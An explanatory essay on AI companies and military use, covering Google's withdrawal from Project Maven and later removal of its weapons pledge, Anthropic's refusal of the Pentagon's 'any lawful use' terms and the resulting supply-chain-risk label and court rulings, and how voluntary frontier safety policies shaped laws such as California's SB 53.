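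## Google's promise not to build weapons

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after thousands of its employees protested against a military contract. It withdrew from defence work that year, kept the promise on its website for almost seven years, and removed it in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the American military use its AI on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

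### The revolt over Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to video from surveillance drones, with Google as its original technology partner. Google's contract was worth around $9 million, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. A Google spokesperson said the software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only" (Fortune, 2018). The company also told staff it was using open-source software available to any cloud customer, according to The Week's *Project Maven*.

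Many employees were not reassured, because software that finds objects in drone footage can help someone decide what to bomb. In a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, they wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,100 people had signed by early April 2018, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018) reported about 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations by mid-May. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

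The employees expected the objection that other companies would do the work anyway. They answered that Microsoft and Amazon's involvement did not make the project "any less risky for Google", according to Common Dreams (2018), and warned that Google would struggle to recruit and keep talented people. They asked Google to stay out of Maven but did not claim that its absence would stop the project.

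On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. It published its AI principles on 7 June, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

### What the principles ruled out

Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- Technology likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a serious risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".
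- Weapons, and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
- Technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
- Technology whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google added that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The promise was much less than the employees had asked for. The words "principal purpose" allow general tools that an army can adapt, and they might not have ruled out Maven itself, since Google had always said that its drone software was non-offensive.

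In October 2018 Google dropped out of bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, credits the principles for the decision in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). They probably did matter, but Google also gave up less by withdrawing because it couldn't do part of the work.

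### Who did the work instead

Maven continued without Google. Microsoft and Amazon stepped in, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*. AI News reported in December 2019 that the data-analysis company Palantir had taken up the work. Palantir has been the main industry partner since then, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

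At least 21 companies have worked on Maven, and one of them, ECS Federal, has led the integration of AI since 2017. Poulson points out in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* that public records don't show what Amazon and Microsoft went on to do, and that Maven also drew on satellite images and social media. It is therefore a little too simple to say that Palantir replaced Google, whose departure left a smaller gap than the headlines suggested.

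Palantir turned the project into a platform that combines data from more than 150 sources, marks possible targets, and recommends which weapons to use against them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the American military used it to supply target coordinates to Ukraine in 2022 and reportedly to process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. About 20 people in one army corps reportedly match the targeting output of a 2,000-person team in the Iraq war. Palantir says people still select and approve the targets.

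The ceiling on Palantir's contract was $480 million in 2024 and rose to $1.3 billion in May 2025, more than 140 times the value of Google's contract. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent programme with stable funding (Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). By September more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The software also came to include Anthropic's Claude, so a lab known for its caution supplied a later version of the project that Google's staff had rejected.

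Google's refusal moved its work on Maven to other companies, which did not follow its example. The refusal may also have delayed Maven or changed its design, but nothing in the programme's later growth suggests that the military went without anything it wanted for long. This outcome is close to that of the two-lab example in which one lab is careful for its own sake and its rival's payoffs stay the same. The protest succeeded by the employees' own standard, because Google was no longer taking part.

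### Military customers under the principles

When Google bought the London AI lab DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders made Google agree that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to TIME. This promise was broader than the principles Google adopted in 2018. DeepMind's leaders hoped an ethics board would govern how the technology was used, but the board met only once, and the 2018 principles soon replaced it. DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged the lab with its other main AI team.

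Meanwhile, Google's cloud business was selling to armed forces. In December 2022 it won a share of the Pentagon cloud contract that replaced JEDI. Google and Amazon also supplied Israel's government, including its defence ministry, under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. The cloud services Google sold to such customers included DeepMind's technology. The principles limited what Google could build for a particular purpose but did not stop it from selling general tools to an army.

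In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of the lab, signed a letter objecting to this. They asked their leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, to cut off military users of DeepMind's technology, and to set up a body to prevent military use in the future. DeepMind's chief operating officer replied at a staff meeting that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of service. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the demands. Some staff told TIME that Google could see so little of what government customers did that it might not be able to tell whether they were breaking those terms.

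Google also became less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it fired more than two dozen employees who demonstrated against Nimbus, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

### The removal in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. It promised "appropriate human oversight", due diligence, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights instead, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

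James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave the reasons in Google's blog post *Responsible AI*. AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general technology that billions of people used. Governments and international bodies had published standards that companies could now follow. The two executives also thought that democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to support national security.

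The argument about competition may justify working with democratic armed forces, but Google was already allowed to do that. The argument doesn't explain why the company needed to entirely drop its rules against weapons and against surveillance that violates international norms. Turner argues that Google could have accepted the case for helping democracies and still refused particular uses.

Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always weighed benefits against harms. The 2018 text did include that test, but it also ruled out weapons without any weighing, so a future executive could not justify building them by arguing that the benefits outweighed the harms.

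### What Google has agreed with the Pentagon

In July 2025, five months after Google removed its promise, the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on documents that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. They show that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon committed only about $2 million to Google at signing, according to *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (EnvZone, 2025).

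In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offered Google's Gemini chatbot to all its personnel. Three months later Google added AI agents for unclassified work (IBTimes UK, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, 2026).

The agreement on classified work followed on 27 April 2026 and allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agreed that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". But Google can't veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

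Suppose a military analyst asks Gemini to pick targets from a set of images, and a safety filter makes the model refuse. If the use is lawful, Google has to help change the filter when the government asks. Google can't forbid the analyst to use the results, and on a classified network it would probably never learn of them. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, reads the contract's "should not" as a wish that the Pentagon can ignore without a breach. Another lawyer, Amos Toh, notes that "appropriate" oversight doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each strike.

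OpenAI had also accepted "all lawful" uses, but said it kept full control of its safety systems. Google's terms therefore look weaker, though outsiders have seen only parts of either contract. Google's spokesperson called the arrangement "a responsible approach to supporting national security" and gave logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance as examples of its work for government agencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

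### The second protest

On the day of the signing, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that this was the only way Google could be sure of avoiding harmful uses, because it would not know about them. Google never announced the deal to its staff, who learned of it from the news.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified work, 2026 |
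|---|---|---|
| What Google supplied | Software to recognise objects in drone video | General-purpose AI models |
| Reported value | About $9 million | Up to $200 million |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 1,000 by early May |
| Resignations | About a dozen | At least four that people announced publicly |
| Result | Google let the contract end | Google kept the contract |

In May, DeepMind staff voted to unionise in the hope of stopping the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI (Fortune, 2026). Turner resigned over the agreement, as did René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security. Mayrhofer wrote that Google's management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026). Two more DeepMind engineers quit over military AI in October. Sofia Liguori told Biddle (2026) that she could not work for a company that would help to kill people. Andreas Kirsch thought that Google's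 oversight was too weak for military and classified work (Dennis, 2026).

Before the deal, Turner had tried to put pressure on Google through Jeff Dean, its chief scientist. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers left but would care a great deal about losing Dean. Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind itself had all signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner organised a petition to Dean and wrote a 25-page proposal that would have required human control over each use of force, banned the AI profiling of people not already under investigation, and created an internal review body. Hassabis sent the proposal to senior policy staff, but Turner says they never evaluated it.

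Dean did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. Turner infers from the lack of binding limits in Google's final contract that Dean never threatened to resign. That is a guess about private conversations, and even a threat might have failed.

Google employees had lost leverage since 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told a Fortune reporter who shares her surname that layoffs and the prospect of AI replacing engineers had weakened staff's position (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues didn't know about the 2026 letter.

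### A norm that held, or one that cost little?

The promise did affect Google's conduct. Google gave up Maven, stayed out of JEDI, and is not publicly known to have built a weapon while the exclusions were in force. Some of that caution continued after Google removed the exclusions. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for software to control drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. A month later, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because of its employees' protest in 2018.

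But Google gave up little to keep the promise. Maven was a tiny contract, Google was not fully qualified for JEDI, and the promise's wording allowed most other military sales. When the government asked for much broader access, Google agreed to terms that look weaker than OpenAI's.

But military revenue can't fully explain the change. A contract with a ceiling of $200 million is also tiny for Google, and the company charges each federal agency only 47 cents a year for Gemini, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, presumably to gain users and influence. By 2025 several rival AI labs were trying to become the government's standard supplier, which none had been doing in 2018, and a company that refused military work risked losing other government business too.

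Refusal had also become politically dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who left Google in 2023, speculated in April 2025 that the company feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons. He had no inside information, but Google was facing antitrust cases at the time. The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic in 2026 made the danger obvious, but it can't explain why Google removed the exclusions a year earlier.

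The product had also changed. Maven was a single project with a known purpose, so employees could recognise it and managers could cancel it. Google's ethics review could still stop a drone-swarm project in 2026 for the same reason. A general model licensed for every lawful use gives reviewers no particular project to reject, so the April agreement might have passed even under the 2018 wording. The exclusions would still have given employees a written rule to cite against the agreement.

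If Google had refused in April 2026, the Pentagon would still have had OpenAI and xAI. On 1 May it named eight companies, including Google, in agreements for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Turner accepts that xAI would have supplied its models whatever Google did. He thinks that if Google had shown independence earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic might have joined it in refusing, and the Pentagon would have found all three much harder to replace than a single company.

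## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand that it allow all lawful uses of its AI, two months before Google accepted the same demand. Anthropic was willing to let the military use Claude for nearly everything, but wanted to keep its exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target without a person deciding. The government responded by ordering its agencies to stop using Claude and labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

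### How the talks broke down

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

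Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and could not change or shut down a model the Pentagon had already installed.

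In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. From December Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

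The American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January added to the distrust. American forces reportedly used Claude in the operation (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

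Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and from other agencies. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

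About an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth announced the label soon afterwards and signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never signed it.

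### What the label does to a company and its customers

The government took four separate steps against Anthropic, and the courts have treated them differently.

| Step | What it required | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's products | A California judge has barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Nobody who does business with the military may do any business with Anthropic | The same judge struck it down |
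| Label under an older defence law | Anthropic may not supply the Pentagon's national security systems | The same judge struck it down |
| Label under a 2018 procurement law | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its contracts and subcontracts | In force, while Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

Hegseth's order to contractors was the most serious threat to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent Anthropic much of its computing power, all sell to the American military. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the military.

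The labels themselves restrict contractors less than Hegseth's order would have. Suppose a company uses Claude to write logistics software for the army and accounting software for shops. Hegseth's order would have made it stop using Claude entirely. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that under the 2018 law, the company has to remove Claude from the army work only if a contracting officer tells it to in writing. It can keep using Claude for the shops. But the Pentagon has asked contractors to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, and a cautious company might find it easier to drop Claude everywhere than to prove it kept the two jobs separate.

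### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's best argument applies even if Anthropic means well. Voters choose the president, and Congress and the courts limit what the armed forces may do, but nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the public. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even without meaning any harm.

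Someone also has to interpret the exclusions. Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer under attack could hardly wait for the company's decision. The two sides also disagree about what the terms cover. In November 2026 Michael told CNBC that the terms rule out "battlefield management" and weapons development, which goes well beyond the two exclusions in the court record.

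The Pentagon denied wanting either of the uses Anthropic had excluded. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he was right, the exclusions would have barely restricted the military, and the argument was mainly over who gets to set the limits.

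Anthropic gave a different reason for each exclusion. Its objection to autonomous weapons was about the product: it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, given the harm a mistake could do. Amodei told Michael that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to deal with. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records that its staff could never read, and a model could turn them into a profile of every person mentioned.

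The argument about weapons seems to me a stronger reason for a supplier to refuse, since manufacturers often decline to sell a product for a job it can't do safely.

It would also no longer hold if the models became reliable enough. The argument about surveillance is that a company should make up for a gap in the law, and the government can fairly answer that closing such gaps is Congress's job. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't have to help anyone exploit the gap in the meantime.

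Neither side's argument required punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon can buy from another company if a supplier won't sell on acceptable terms, and Anthropic never disputed that. The government's argument about accountability in war is a poor reason to stop the federal housing finance agency from using Claude.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the label under the older law until she decided the case. The administration then removed the labels she had blocked and let agencies resume using Claude, according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026).

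In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that the constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same anyway.

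Government lawyers argued that the dispute was about a contract, so no protected speech was involved. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had been taking part in a public debate about AI in war and surveillance. The lawyers did not dispute that the measures would discourage others. Lin relied largely on what officials had written to determine the motive. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In a four-page memo containing the government's whole rationale for the label, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

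Lin also thought the security concern was unconvincing. The Pentagon had accepted the same two exclusions for two years while praising Claude. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he called it a danger. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not do so, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risk from future versions. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect.

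Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond before punishing it, and that the older law covers sabotage by an adversary, which Anthropic was not. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

On 10 September Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. He was right about the law, because Lin had no power over the label under the 2018 act. Congress assigned challenges to that label to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

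### The Washington ruling

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second label while it considered the case. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, the court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that money could not repair, but thought the balance of interests favoured the government. The court upheld the label on 25 September by two votes to one.

The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use, whereas the older law mentions only an adversary. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one such case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial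 version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority accepted that Anthropic could not access an installed model, but the Pentagon would need newer versions, and Anthropic would train each of them.

The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". They held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. This seems to conflict with Lin's reading of much the same evidence, though each court may be partly right. Hegseth had demanded "any lawful use" in every contract since January, so the Pentagon would probably have dropped Anthropic even if Amodei had kept quiet. The refusal alone is a much weaker explanation for a government-wide ban, or for an order telling private companies to stop dealing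 with Anthropic.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed with words like "sabotage", meant deceptive and subversive acts, and that the law did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. In California, Lin made her injunction permanent, and National Law Review's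 *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action there in October. The government's appeal against her March order had been on hold while both sides waited for the Washington ruling.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost some business before Lin intervened. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. In an estimate made for a lawsuit, the company forecast that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

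Anthropic kept growing after it refused the Pentagon's terms. Investors had valued it at $380 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, and its share price in the November listing implied a value of about $1.5 trillion. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In May SpaceX, a military supplier, agreed to rent Anthropic a whole data centre. But Anthropic grew while Lin's injunction protected it from the broadest measures, so its success doesn't show that those measures were harmless.

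A better test of sincerity is what Anthropic's leaders expected when they refused. Giving up $200 million would have proved little, but on 26 February they also faced an explicit threat from Hegseth and had no court order to protect them. Michael accused the company of using the talks for publicity, and a public refusal did suit its reputation for caution. Still, publicity alone seems a poor reason to risk billions of dollars and a fight with the president. The refusal is some of the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept losses for a principle.

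Anthropic's refusal doesn't show that AI companies will accept losses for every principle. The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy without the promise to pause took effect on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth. Anthropic therefore gave up a limit on itself in the same week that it kept one on its customers. Refusing the Pentagon put a lot of revenue at risk, but it did not require the company to stop training models.

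The dispute probably improved Anthropic's standing in some circles. Fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting it in Washington, including 149 former judges, retired military leaders, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Some cared more about the punishment than about the exclusions. Trade associations, for instance, feared that the government could punish their members in the same way. The employees' support suggests that Anthropic had sympathisers at the companies it competes with for staff, though that is only indirect evidence about recruitment.

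### What other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called the protections OpenAI had announced "safety theater".

Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI published principles stating that its Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, these limits cover both of Anthropic's exclusions and add another. But OpenAI had also accepted all lawful uses. Both statements can be true if the limits only repeat what law and Pentagon policy already forbid, in which case they would not restrict surveillance that is harmful but legal. OpenAI's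 summary of its own contracts is not enough to establish whether the limits go further than that.

Google's April agreement also mentioned both subjects, but in weaker terms, as things its system "should not" be used for. Less is known about xAI. It presumably accepted the standard clause, since Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and his January order applied to all AI contracts.

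Anthropic's refusal may have helped get wording about surveillance and autonomous weapons into its rivals' contracts. Once the dispute was public, a lab that signed without such wording would have had to explain the omission to its staff. But OpenAI may have wanted the limits anyway, and its deal came too quickly for Anthropic's punishment to have shaped much of it.

If OpenAI's limits are as firm as they sound, the Pentagon's different treatment of the two companies is hard to explain. By the Washington majority's reasoning, a supplier that can train its limits into future models is a risk whatever its motives, and OpenAI trains its models too. Either the Pentagon thinks OpenAI's limits won't interfere with its work, or it objected more to Anthropic's conduct than to its limits.

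### Whether the military lost anything

The military kept using Claude, including in the war with Iran, while it looked for replacements. Michael told reporters that by 10 September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models, and that it had moved Project Maven months earlier. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had a strong incentive to say this. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, but mostly blamed the government's platform, which could not run agents or connect to email.

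The Pentagon took about six months to replace most of what Claude did for it. Michael concluded that relying on a single company's model had been a mistake, and the department now buys from several. The next lab to refuse will therefore have less leverage than Anthropic had.

Anthropic kept more influence where it had something nobody else could offer. Its Mythos model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and in April the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May, while his department was defending the label in court. Seventeen former national security officials cited the model in October as an example of what the country could lose from the exclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

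There is no public sign that the refusal changed what the military does. The refusal could not have prevented mass surveillance or autonomous attacks if the Pentagon never planned them, and if they were planned, the Pentagon could try other suppliers' models. But outsiders can't see how the military uses AI on classified networks, so they can't rule out that the publicity made officials more careful.

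The effect on other companies could work against Anthropic's aims. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The former officials similarly argued that no company can promise to sell its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a blacklisting. If both rulings stand, a lab that insists on limits can lose its military business, but the government can't use that refusal to justify driving away its other customers.

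## AI companies and the making of AI law

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it bound only itself, and other suppliers took over most of the work. A law would have bound those suppliers too. Defenders of the labs therefore rely heavily on the argument that careful companies try out a safety practice voluntarily, show that it is affordable, and then help lawmakers make it compulsory.

In 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Amodei publicly opposed the ban and called for a national standard for disclosing AI companies' safety policies (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). He pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies although no federal law required it. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky had compared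 the companies' commitments to the rough first version of a product, which people improve by using it. He wanted policymakers to encourage that process instead of imposing detailed rules or waiting for the science to mature.

### What the laws copied

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the clearest example. The legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had already adopted frontier safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. New York's RAISE Act follows the California law closely. The European Union's AI Act sets general duties for the most capable models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet them. Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then show that they comply with the act in some other way.

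| In the companies' frameworks | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written safety policy | The company must publish it and follow it | Same as California | The company must follow it and send it to the EU's AI Office |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | The company must explain how it sets and checks them | Same as California | The company must decide in advance which levels of risk are acceptable |
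| Protection of model weights | The company must describe it | Same as California | The company must protect them from outsiders and its own staff |
| A report on each new model | Public | Public | Sent to the AI Office |
| Stopping when safeguards fall short | Not required | Not required | The company must not go ahead if it judges the risk unacceptable |

So the claim that voluntary practice becomes law is largely true of the paperwork, but the most demanding part of Anthropic's 2023 policy, the promise to pause, did not get into either American law. A version of it got into the European code, though each company decides for itself what counts as an acceptable risk. Anthropic signed the code seven months before it dropped the promise from its own policy.

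SB 53 also made the companies' own promises enforceable. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer doesn't follow its published framework, but the developer still writes that framework. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as well. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complains that the compliance framework is weaker and contains nothing binding about models that Anthropic uses only internally. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi. If a company can be fined for breaking one document but not another, it will tend to put its more ambitious promises in the one that carries no fine.

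### How aviation did it

Aviation also had voluntary standards before it had regulators. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, but the United States had no federal law on aircraft safety until the Air Commerce Act of 1926. In the meantime, flying clubs licensed pilots, engineers agreed on standards for parts, and insurers inspected planes. Much of the industry wanted the 1926 law because crashes frightened away customers and investors. The act made the federal government responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people.

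Regulation has come faster for AI than it did for aviation, with only two years between Anthropic's first safety policy and SB 53. But the aviation law required inspectors to check the aircraft, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe their own checks. The whole airline industry also had a commercial reason to want inspectors, because careless airlines had killed their own passengers in public view. An AI company's customers, by contrast, may never notice a weak safeguard against bioweapons.

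In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei used the FAA as his model for regulating AI. He argued that disclosure had been the right first step while nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that governments should now require independent testing and be able to block a release. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The FAA's history also shows the risk of relying on a company to inspect itself. The agency let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

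### SB 1047, the bill that failed

California had tried a stronger law first. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024.

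OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules of this kind belonged in federal law and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it.

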